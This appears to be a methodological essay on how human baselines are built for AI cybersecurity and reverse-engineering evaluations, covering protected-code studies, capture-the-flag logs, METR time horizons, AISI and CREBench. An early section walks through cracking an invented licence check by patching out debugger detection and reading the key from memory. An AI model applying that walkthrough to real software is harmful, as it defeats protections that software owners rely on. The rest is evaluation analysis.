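*How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed account of professionals attacking protected software. Three companies had teams of professional hackers attack a media player, a licence manager of about 58,000 lines and a one-time password system. Each program had the combination of protections that its developers thought most effective. The team attacking the licence manager, for instance, had to forge a valid licence key.

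The teams wrote reports after they finished, and seven researchers annotated these reports to identify what the hackers had done and why. The reports didn't record how long the hackers spent on each activity. They are also the hackers' own accounts, so they may make the work look more orderly than it was.

The teams regarded undoing a protection as difficult and laborious. They preferred to change the program, or interfere with it as it ran, so that the protection no longer mattered. If a program called a function to check for tampering, they could intercept the call and return a false answer. If its code was encrypted, they could let the program decrypt it and then take a copy. Before committing to an approach, they estimated how much work it would take and looked for the easiest option.

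They did sometimes undo a protection with the help of software. To deal with opaque predicates, they ran the program to see which branches it took. They also used symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead down each branch. A branch that no input can reach is safe to ignore.

The hackers adapted existing tools where they could and usually wrote new ones only as a last resort, because that could take a lot of work. The main exception was the loader, a small program that loads part of the target and runs it in isolation. The team attacking the licence manager wrote a loader for one of the manager's libraries. Of Votipka's 16 participants, eight rewrote parts of a program to compare its behaviour with that of their own version, and five patched the binary to force it down a particular path.

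In 2019, the same project published a longer paper that also covers the winner of a public hacking challenge. Zhang and colleagues treat the 2017 paper as reporting experiments that are also in the 2019 paper, so the two are not independent evidence about the professional teams.

Neither paper included novices. Beginners might also look for a way around a protection, and might even do so sooner because they have less to lose by abandoning the code. But they probably lack the knowledge to tell which shortcuts are likely to work.

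### One licence check, two routes

An invented example shows how much the choice of route can matter. A program builds the right licence key for each user and compares it with the key the user typed:

```c
make_key(name, good);            // builds the right key for this user
if (strcmp(typed, good) == 0)    // 0 means the two texts are identical
    unlock();
else
    show("Invalid licence");
```

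An obfuscator has flattened `make_key` into 200 blocks and added opaque predicates. The program also quits if it detects a debugger. The task is to find the key for a user called Ana.

A novice might open the main function and follow the calls to `make_key`. The function's name is missing from the binary, but the function is large and obviously complicated, so it seems important. The novice traces the state variable from block to block, spends an hour in a branch that never runs, and keeps returning to earlier blocks to check what they did. With enough time and patience, this could produce the key.

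An expert might type a wrong key, see "Invalid licence" and search the binary for that text, which leads to the comparison. The expert guesses that one of the two texts being compared is the right key and starts a debugger to find out. The program detects the debugger and quits, so the expert finds the check and changes it to always report that there is no debugger, as one of Votipka's participants did with a piece of malware. The expert then halts the program at the comparison, reads Ana's key from the program's memory and types it in to confirm. None of these steps requires reading the 200 blocks.

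If the task were to produce keys for any user, the expert could write a short program that calls `make_key` with different names, without understanding how the function works. A better licence check would never build the right key in memory. In that case, the expert could change the program so that it always unlocks, which would let someone use the software but wouldn't give them a valid key to submit.

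The difference between real novices and experts will not be this clear. A novice who has just learned to use a debugger might find the shortcut, and an expert might miss it.

### What task rules take away

Evaluators often restrict how people may solve a task. They might forbid debugging so that everyone works from the same code listing, or forbid changes to the program so that nobody can skip the part being tested. In the licence example, a ban on debugging would leave the expert with the same 200 blocks as the novice.

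Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes with a debugger and three hours without one, while a novice would never have thought of using a debugger and needs nine hours either way. The expert is 27 times as fast as the novice when both can choose their methods, but only three times as fast when debuggers are banned. If evaluators also forbid scripts, they remove the symbolic execution and small loaders that Ceccato's professionals used. These rules may shrink the measured gap between experts and everyone else by preventing experts from using some of their skills.

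Banning people from running programs would not necessarily eliminate the gap between novices and experts. In Mantovani's study, where nobody could run anything, people who often reverse engineered software still took less than half as long as those who sometimes did. A ban could widen the gap if novices depend on a debugger because they read code poorly. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to similar people with and without the restrictions, which none of these studies did.

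## Competition results as human baselines

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams solve security puzzles that each hide a string called the flag. Entrants can run the programs, write scripts and take any shortcut that leads to the flag, so the results reflect skills that many experiments exclude. The organiser's log records which team submitted which flag and when. AI evaluators use these logs to rank an AI system among human teams, or to estimate how long a challenge takes people.

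### What the clock measures

A competition log rarely records how long anyone worked. Suppose a competition opens at 9:00 and a player downloads four binaries, A to D, at 10:00. The player solves A at 10:40, starts on B, takes an hour for lunch and solves B at 13:10. A teammate then arrives, and they solve C together at 14:10. They look at D for a few minutes and never return to it.

| Challenge | Time since the event opened | Time since download | Actual work |
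|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 h 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| B | 4 h 10 min | 3 h 10 min | 1 h 30 min |
| C | 5 h 10 min | 4 h 10 min | 2 person-hours |
| D | none | none | a few minutes |

Evaluators usually have the times in one of the two middle columns but want those in the last. Challenge C looks like the hardest of the three solved challenges partly because the players left it until the end. In a competition that runs for several days, these times can also include sleep. Teamwork can make the times understate the effort, because an hour of work by three people on one challenge is recorded as one hour.

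D complicates success rates. It counts as a failure if the evaluator includes every team that opened the file, but the evaluator can't tell from the log whether a team glanced at the file or struggled with it for two days.

### First solve times in Cybench

Cybench, which Zhang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2024, is a benchmark of 40 challenges from four competitions. Six of the challenges involve reverse engineering. The first solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, but they come from different kinds of records.

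Seventeen challenges came from a 4,493-team event run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts competitions and sells security training. The researchers found no record of first solves, so for each challenge they used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved everything, measured from the start of the event. A team outside those eight may have solved a challenge sooner. The times also include any time the eight teams had already spent on other challenges.

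For one challenge from a Hong Kong competition, the researchers had to guess when it was released. The organisers released a second wave of challenges 4 hours into the event and announced the first solves at 4 hours 52 minutes. Because the challenge was labelled "easy", the researchers assumed it belonged to the second wave and recorded a solve time of 52 minutes. If it had been available from the beginning, the solve time would have been more than five times as long.

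The fastest of many teams will usually be much quicker than a typical solver, but timing from the start of the event can overstate how long even that team worked on the challenge. These errors may not cancel out, so an evaluator shouldn't treat 24 hours 54 minutes as 25 hours of expert work.

First solve times can put tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty even if they are wrong about how long the tasks take, and they ranked the challenges well for the AI models of 2024. Without hints, the models between them solved 73% of the challenges with first solve times of up to 11 minutes and none of those with longer times.

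The best model in that first round of tests solved 17.5% of the challenges, with one attempt at each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% over ten attempts per challenge, and the company considers the benchmark saturated. Cybench can therefore no longer be used to rank leading models. It also can't be used to estimate their time horizons, because finding the point where the success rate drops to 50% requires failures.

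### A time horizon based on the top teams

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two competitions in which Palisade Research, which studies AI's hacking abilities, ran tracks for AI agents. The first, AI vs. Humans, had 20 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that entrants could solve on their own computers. The organisers had aimed to make them hard enough that one of their own agents would solve only about half, but four of the seven agents in the competition solved 19, which left too few failures to estimate a time horizon.

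The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, was harder. It had 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams, and the best AI agent, CAI, solved 20 challenges. Petrov and Volkov measured solve time as Hack The Box does, from a team's first access to a challenge's files or server until it submits the flag. They compared the AI results with the median solve time of top human teams on each challenge, then fitted a curve to find the human solve time at which the AI success rate was 50%.

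The abstract describes the result as about an hour of effort for a median participant, but the main graph uses the top 1% of human teams. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that graph's figure as 1.3 hours.

This measure is a better basis for a baseline than a first solve time because it uses many teams instead of only the fastest, and the clock starts only when a team opens the challenge. But if a team downloads everything at the start, its clock runs on all 62 challenges at once. The times are also for teams, which averaged 2.3 registered players. If everyone on an average team had worked on the same challenge throughout, 78 minutes would be nearly three person-hours.

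Another difficulty is that Petrov and Volkov define expertise by a team's rank in the same competition. Faster teams rank higher, so choosing the top 1% partly selects for short times. Mantovani's study did much the same by using speed to define its experts. A separate measure, such as results in earlier competitions, would avoid this problem.

The horizon stayed within the same order of magnitude when the percentile that counted as expert was changed. That is reassuring, but weaker teams may have solved so few of the hardest challenges that the times for those challenges still came mostly from the strongest teams.

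Some AI failures also had little to do with how long a challenge takes people. About two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to another machine, and Palisade's own agents could not do this well. Its version of Claude Code solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first competition and 5 of 62 in the second. Better software around the same model might have raised the horizon without changing the human times.

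### What a place on the leaderboard means

CAI finished 20th in AI vs. Humans, which puts it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams but only the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. In Cyber Apocalypse it came 859th, just outside the top 10% of registered teams and in the top 22% of those with at least one solve. Neither group is ideal for comparison, because registered teams include some that never took part, while counting only teams with a solve leaves out those that tried and failed.

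The strength of the field matters even more. Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven competitions in 2025, five of which used puzzles.

| Competition | Claude's place | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, aimed at high-school students | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| AI vs. Humans | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| Airbnb, for invited technology companies | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |
| PlaidCTF | not given | 0 |
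| DEF CON qualifier | not given | 0 |

Within about six weeks, Claude went from the top 3% in PicoCTF to solving nothing in two of the hardest competitions. Either result, reported alone, would give a very different impression of how Claude compared with people. The zeros should also be compared with human scores, since about 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF, one of the two competitions, solved nothing either.

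The other two events were network defence competitions for college teams. Claude came 10th of 28 in the first and 6th of 9 in the second. Anthropic acknowledges that the organisers of the first competition attacked Claude's network less aggressively than the human teams' networks. In the second, the human teams also had to defend physical devices, such as security cameras, but Claude didn't.

Placings also depend on how long the competition lasts. In the Airbnb event, Claude was in 4th place after solving 13 challenges in the first hour. It solved only two more over the next two days, while human teams had time to work through harder problems.

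In AI vs. Humans, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible for it was moving house. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time. Anthropic also ran several copies of Claude on different challenges at once, so Claude's speed was that of a team. The competition time did not include preparation. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent, while the developer of another agent that solved 19 challenges had spent 17 hours.

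Neither Anthropic nor Petrov and Volkov report reverse engineering results separately. AI vs. Humans contained only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges, and the four best agents in Palisade's table can have missed at most one reverse engineering challenge each. PlaidCTF also included reverse engineering challenges, and Claude solved none of them. These results provide little evidence about obfuscation, because neither account describes how the binaries were protected.

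### Did AI help the weaker teams in NeuroGrid?

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour, 36-challenge competition for human-only teams and teams with AI agents. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 958 human-only and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. It divides the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human-only teams' rate, then averages these ratios.

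| Teams compared | AI solve rate ÷ human-only solve rate |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

Press accounts drew opposite conclusions about weaker teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the AI advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, while SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) claimed the opposite in its headline.

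The two accounts use different measurements. According to the organiser, lower-ranked AI teams solved more challenges than lower-ranked human-only teams. Hack The Box also reported that "lower-performing" AI teams were 12.5% slower, which it blamed on agents getting stuck in unproductive loops.

The report measures speed only among teams that solved a challenge, so the slower times don't show that AI held anyone back. As in the earlier example of novices with a helpful AI system, extra finishers can make a group look slower even if everyone in it became faster. The weaker AI teams did better on solve rates, which include failures, so the headline's claim that AI hindered rookies has little support.

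Help Net Security also wrote that, among all solving teams, AI teams were marginally slower, whereas the organiser's report puts them at 43% faster. The report compares median times, and comparing means instead could reverse the result if a few AI teams were very slow.

### How much of the advantage came from AI?

The average ratio of 3.2 exaggerates the difference in the number of challenges solved, because averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solve. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 6% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 6, which average 4, but the AI teams solve only 2.2 times as many challenges overall.

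The report's other figures allow a rough check. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%. Including the active teams that solved nothing lowers these rates to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of roughly 2.7.

Teams that solved nothing account for nearly half of that remaining advantage (on a logarithmic scale). They made up 517 of the 958 human-only teams but only 33 of the 120 AI teams. Some of the 517 may have opened one puzzle out of curiosity and left. Such casual visitors were probably rarer among the AI teams, because their members had to connect an agent to the platform first.

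Teams also chose whether to compete with AI. They were not assigned at random, although the report calls the event a "controlled comparison", so the people who entered agents may have been more skilled or more committed to begin with. *Neurogrid CTF*, a write-up of the event (0ca, 2025), also mentions a separate incentive for AI teams, $50,000 in AI credits for the top three.

0ca's entry came fifth among the AI teams. He solved no challenges by hand, and mostly launched the agents, waited for them to stop and prompted them to try something else. His result is closer to AI working alone, although the report describes such teams as "AI-augmented" with humans in the loop. The AI group's results therefore mix a comparison of AI with people and a comparison of people with and without AI.

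The narrowing from 3.2 to 1.69 is just as hard to interpret. The report links the ranking tiers to early-career, mid-career and elite staff, but AI may have changed a team's rank. A group of beginners with an excellent agent could have finished near the top. Also, if the percentiles apply within each group, the top 5% contains about six AI teams and 48 human-only ones, so one or two unusual AI teams could move the ratio considerably.

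The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. There were eight times as many human-only teams as AI teams, so the best human-only team would probably have beaten the best AI team even if the two groups had been equally good on average.

Hack The Box sells training, and its report recommends more training for staff at every level. This is a reason to be careful with the report's interpretation of the results, especially its claims about careers, but less of a reason to doubt the solve counts, which come from submitted flags.

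For reverse engineering, the report gives a ratio of 2.17, well below the overall 3.2. This figure more likely covers all teams than elite teams alone. The report cites it when describing elite teams as near parity in the category, but a group that solves challenges at twice the rate of another is not near parity. If the figure does cover all teams, AI teams had a smaller advantage in reverse engineering than in most categories, and the best human-only teams nearly matched the best AI teams.

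### Many people, but a particular kind of task

The strongest argument for competition data is the number of participants. The six experiments on deliberately protected native code in Zhang and De Sutter's review had 41 participants in total, while Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 registered players. Palisade offered only $7,500 in prizes to attract AI teams and got the human results from the organiser. Players want to win, use their own tools, and submit flags that are either right or wrong. If the challenges are new, a model is also unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

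But competition players are experts in one kind of task. Top human players in AI vs. Humans told Petrov and Volkov that they were fast because they had learned the standard techniques for such puzzles from years of competing. They also knew that every challenge had a solution and that they only had to find one string to finish it. A professional who receives a large protected application can't count on either, and Ceccato's industrial teams had thirty days for such work. A competitor's two hours on a puzzle therefore can't serve as a baseline for a malware analyst's time on an unfamiliar program.

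Competition data are good evidence that some people can solve a challenge within a certain time, and they can help evaluators rank challenges by difficulty. They are much weaker evidence of how long a typical professional would take. Organisers could make the data more useful by publishing how many teams opened each challenge, how large those teams were and when each team last worked on it.

Human-only results are also becoming harder to find. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 competition for businesses had registered an AI agent, as had 33 of the top 100. These numbers would not include players who consulted a chatbot without registering an agent. The median solve came 13.8 hours after the start, down from 26.1 hours in 2024. The company notes that the challenges and entrants had also changed and that it can't isolate the cause.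 Evaluators who want to know what people can do without AI could use results from older competitions, but solutions to many of their challenges are now online, and AI models may have been trained on them.

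## Professionals timed on evaluation tasks

Competition logs record when a team submitted a flag, but rarely how long anyone worked on it. To measure working time, evaluators can hire professionals, give them the same tasks as the AI system and record how long they take. This is expensive. METR spent more than $150,000 on human attempts for its first time-horizon paper, according to a METR researcher's reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who had written one of the tasks. HCAST is METR's main collection of tasks, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning.

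### From human times to a time horizon

A time horizon turns many human times and AI results into one number. Evaluators start with tasks that a program can score automatically. They pay professionals to attempt each task and combine the successful times into a single figure, *t*. They also run the AI system several times on each task (METR uses six to eight runs) and record whether it passed. Then they fit a curve that predicts the AI system's success rate from the human time. The formula that Kwa and colleagues use can be written as

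*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the probability that the AI system succeeds, *h* is its 50% time horizon and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, whatever the value of *β*.

Take an AI system with a horizon of 2 hours and a *β* of 1.

| Human time | Predicted AI success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
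| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 11% |

Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. That ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons.

The evaluator estimates *h* and *β* by finding the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Kwa and colleagues give similar tasks less weight, so nine variants of one puzzle count as much as three unrelated tasks.

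A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI system's chance of success on a particular 2-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

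The curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks can also affect its predictions for short ones. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations that progress on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Suppose a new model solves a few very long tasks, and the fit moves from *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1 to *h* = 3 hours and *β* = 0.75. The 50% horizon rises by half, but the 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to 28, even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

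### Who METR timed

METR's contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, but the cybersecurity specialists had less than the software engineers. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. On HCAST tasks they could earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. METR discarded attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

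METR obtained some human times differently. Its own employees did the shortest tasks, which take seconds, in a web app with a more precise timer. For seven machine learning research tasks, contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR rated each of these tasks at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Those contractors were allowed to use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than it would have been without them.

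METR staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain an odd result in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI systems barely increases with human time. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

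### Failed attempts

METR kept the 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460 at HCAST tasks, and it measures each task's length by the geometric mean of the successful times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* argues that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because METR generally stopped people at eight hours and let them drop tasks that weren't going well.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring failed attempts. Estimating how the chance of success grows with time would have taken far more attempts than they could afford. They also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The payment scheme added to these failures, since contractors could often earn more by guessing or giving up early and moving on to another task.

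These are good reasons not to treat a failed attempt as proof that a task is beyond a professional, but weaker reasons for discarding the time spent on it, which an analysis that allows for censored times could use.

METR also fitted the curve it uses for AI systems to its contractors' successes and failures. The contractors' time horizon was about 1.5 hours, although they were paid for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper, was already ahead of them in 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the payment scheme. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even imperfect human success rates are a better standard than a fixed 50%, because people also become less reliable on longer tasks. The disagreement depends on how many contractors failed because the task was hard and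 how many because trying harder didn't pay. METR could find out by repeating some of the long tasks with a payment scheme that rewards persistence.

### Contractors and insiders

A skilled person who already knows a program can work far faster than one who doesn't. Kwa and colleagues took five real problems from METR's own code and compared the staff who maintained it with contractors, giving details for two of the problems.

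| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| An error caused by a missing file | 5 minutes, acceptable as it was | 81 minutes, acceptable as it was |
| A flaw in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes, acceptable as it was | 113 minutes, needed further changes |

Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as maintainers. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better, which suggests that a time horizon is closer to the time a capable newcomer needs than to the time an insider needs. If the same ratio held generally, a 2-hour horizon in contractor time would be only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. Five problems from one code base are too few to establish a general ratio, but they show that "expert time" can differ by a factor of ten depending on which experts are timed.

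The same ambiguity exists in reverse engineering. An analyst who has followed a malware family for years may recognise a new sample in minutes, while an equally skilled analyst who has never seen the family has to work it out from scratch. An unfamiliar binary is the fairer test if the AI system hasn't seen it either, but the resulting time doesn't measure how long the specialist would take.

Kwa and colleagues at METR say that the ratings of long tasks are probably too short, because they omit failed attempts. METR also says on its measurements page that its human times are probably too long, because professionals know more about the tasks in their own jobs. Both can be true, since the same rating can underestimate the time a typical contractor needs and overestimate the time an insider needs.

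### Estimates in place of measurements

Some tasks have no usable human time, usually because nobody or too few people succeeded. In METR's first paper, this was true of 21 of 169 tasks (12%). In the larger set that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% of 228 tasks used experts' estimates instead of measured times. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks more often have guessed times. The guesses are therefore concentrated at the task lengths where the newest models' horizons lie.

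The critic who wrote a task for METR describes how METR made one of these estimates. No contractor ever solved the task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the critic had recruited. The critic and the tester both earned more if the reported time was longer. The critic says that they reported honestly but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also list a longer time for the easy version of the task (18 hours) than for the hard version (10 hours).

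But when the critic repeated METR's analysis without the tasks whose times were estimated, the trend hardly changed, possibly because AI systems at the time failed nearly all of these tasks. A system with a 1-hour horizon is expected to fail a task whether it takes 10 hours or 18, so an error in the estimate makes little difference. Such errors will matter more once models begin to solve these tasks.

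SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, allows a direct comparison of estimated and measured times. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that their contractors took longer than estimated, especially on the easiest problems. Underestimating easy problems more than hard ones can make AI progress look faster than it is. Suppose an older model's horizon is really 10 minutes and a newer one's is 80 minutes, a difference of three doublings. If the estimates are half what they should be for easy tasks but accurate for hard ones, the older model appears to have a 5-minute horizon, and the same progress looks like four doublings. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

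The annotators imagined someone who already knew the code, so part of the gap reflects that familiarity rather than an error of judgment. Evaluators who ask experts for estimates should therefore specify exactly who is assumed to be doing the task.

### How an error in human time moves the horizon

The curve depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. If every human time is twice what it should be, the fitted horizon will be too, and the mistake can't be detected from the AI results. The estimated rate of progress is less vulnerable to this error, because a constant factor scales the horizons of old and new models equally and cancels out when they are compared.

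Errors that grow with task length do not cancel out. The AI system in the first example has a true horizon of 2 hours. Suppose its success rates follow the curve exactly, and an evaluator rates each task using only the times of successful human attempts, with an eight-hour limit and the same spread of solve times as before (σ = 1).

| True median human time | AI success | Recorded human time |
|---|---|---|
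| 15 minutes | 89% | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 67% | 57 minutes |
| 4 hours | 33% | 2.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 11% | 4.4 hours |

Fitting the curve to the recorded times gives a horizon of about 1 hour 23 minutes, but the true horizon is 45% longer. The error would be greater for a stronger model, whose horizon depends more on the long tasks, so it also makes progress look slower than it is.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how such errors affect the results from METR's data. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which is close to the invented example. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 2 hours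 could be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the time ratings for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the doubling time could change.

Most of these errors would matter less if there were many tasks of every length. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's data contained only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range of the leading models' horizons in 2025. By early 2026 the problem was a shortage of longer tasks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

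In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the capabilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure. Longer tasks would help, but measuring how long humans take to complete them is expensive. Four successful attempts at a 30-hour task would take 120 hours of professional work, and failed attempts would add to that.

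### Timed experts in cybersecurity

METR's horizons mostly describe software work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own set of security tasks, in which models must find and exploit weaknesses. Some involve reverse engineering. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, reports that the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in the set. For the rest, AISI uses experts' estimates of how long the tasks take, which it says could be too high or too low.

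If every estimated time were twice the true time, and the estimated tasks were spread evenly across the set, the horizon would be about 1.6 times too long. The actual size and direction of the error are unknown. AISI could learn more by asking experts to estimate how long the tasks it has already timed would take, without showing them the results, and publishing the estimates alongside the measured times.

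AISI reports 80% horizons, which are shorter than the 50% horizons that METR emphasises. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for these horizons at 8 months, and by February 2026 at 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

Those two models reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, the longest lasts 12 hours, and AISI has few human times for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). When a model solves every task, a longer horizon always fits the results at least as well as a shorter one, so the data can set a lower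 bound on the horizon but not an upper one. AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

Lyptus Research also applied the time-horizon method to security in 2026, with ten professionals providing the human baseline. The leading models had horizons of about three hours, and much longer ones when they were allowed more tokens, although the human times were the same in both cases. A claim that a model can do three hours of expert work is therefore incomplete without the amount of computation it was allowed. Human times are similarly incomplete without the tools people used.

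### Professionals and AI agents on a live network

In December 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which compared ten professionals with several AI agents on the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a network with its owner's permission. ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. About 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid.

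This experiment was more realistic than a puzzle with one hidden flag, but it couldn't produce a solve time, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a live network contains, so nobody can tell when they have found them all. It instead measured how much each participant found in the time available. The results depend heavily on the software around the model, since existing agents such as Codex did worse than most of the professionals. Only ten people took part, so ARTEMIS could easily have ranked differently against another group. The researchers noted that AI agents raised more false alarms than people and had trouble with graphical interfaces. The trouble with interfaces would matter in reverse engineering, where many professionals work in graphical disassemblers and debuggers.

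### Three experts and 48 encrypted checks

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for reverse engineering itself. Each of its 432 challenges is a stripped binary that encrypts the user's input and compares the result with a stored value. To find the accepted input, a solver must identify the encryption algorithm, recover the key and reverse the encryption. The researchers wrote their own versions of 48 algorithms, hid the key in three ways, and compiled each program at three levels of difficulty.

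The easiest level uses no compiler optimisation, the middle level uses a lot, and the hardest adds light obfuscation. Encryption algorithms often contain tables of well-known numbers, which analysts and their tools recognise. The obfuscated programs store these tables in scrambled form and restore them when they run. A tool that searches for known tables identified 20 of the 48 algorithms before this change and one afterwards.

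Three experts worked on 48 of the obfuscated programs, with up to two hours for each program. One was a researcher with over 20 years of reverse engineering experience, another a security engineer with seven years, and the third a doctoral student who had developed three cryptographic libraries. They could use the usual analysis tools and anything they found online, but could not ask a language model for help. Both people and models could earn 25 points for each of four tasks: naming the algorithm, extracting the key, rewriting the program's encryption in Python, and finding the accepted input.

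The experts averaged 92.19 points out of 100. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 64.04 and found the accepted input in 59% of challenges. Chen and colleagues report a human lead of 28.15 points, but the experts' average covers only 48 programs at the hardest level, while GPT-5.4's covers all 432 challenges. Models generally scored lower as difficulty increased, so a comparison on the same 48 programs would probably have shown a larger gap.

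Other features of the comparison may have helped or hurt GPT-5.4. It received credit for the best of three attempts at each challenge, but the researchers limited it to 30 rounds of interaction and 600,000 tokens, and their own software may have held it back. In a test on the obfuscated programs with the most awkward type of key, with one attempt each, GPT-5.4 averaged 32.77 points with the researchers' software and 45.29 with Codex, OpenAI's commercial agent. The comparison dates from April 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so it is not evidence that experts are still ahead.

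The experts easily located the keys and scored almost full marks for extracting them, but they had trouble naming the algorithm, partly because there was little public information about some of the algorithms. Models were especially prone to mistake an unfamiliar algorithm for a famous one. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered "AES", the most widely used of these algorithms, 306 times. In unsuccessful runs, models tended to get into long, repetitive debugging sessions, whereas in successful runs they used the debugger briefly to check a specific point, much as Votipka's experienced reverse engineers did.

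CREBench documents its experts better than any other baseline in this area, but its baseline is still narrow. It measures the points experts earn within a two-hour limit, so it doesn't show how long an expert needs. Three people are too few to show how much experts vary. The programs contain none of the flattened control flow or virtualization that commercial protections use. Chen and colleagues left out tools such as Tigress because the resulting code is often too long for a model to read at once, and because they wanted to test knowledge of cryptography more than resistance to obfuscation.

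### Harder binaries, with no human scores

SRE-Bench is much closer to commercial software. Columbia University's DAPLab developed it with the University of California, Berkeley, and Vals AI, a model evaluation company that hosts the benchmark's public leaderboard. Reverse engineering experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, which average 16,900 lines of code. They then added combinations of 44 techniques that hinder analysis, producing 262 binaries with six questions each. Because the programs are private, models can't have been trained on their source code.

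The best of five models earned 61.4% of the available marks on an average binary and fully solved 31.5% of the binaries. DAPLab gives no human scores, so these figures can be used to compare the models with each other but not with professionals. The 5,000 hours were spent building the programs, so they don't indicate how long it would take to reverse engineer them.

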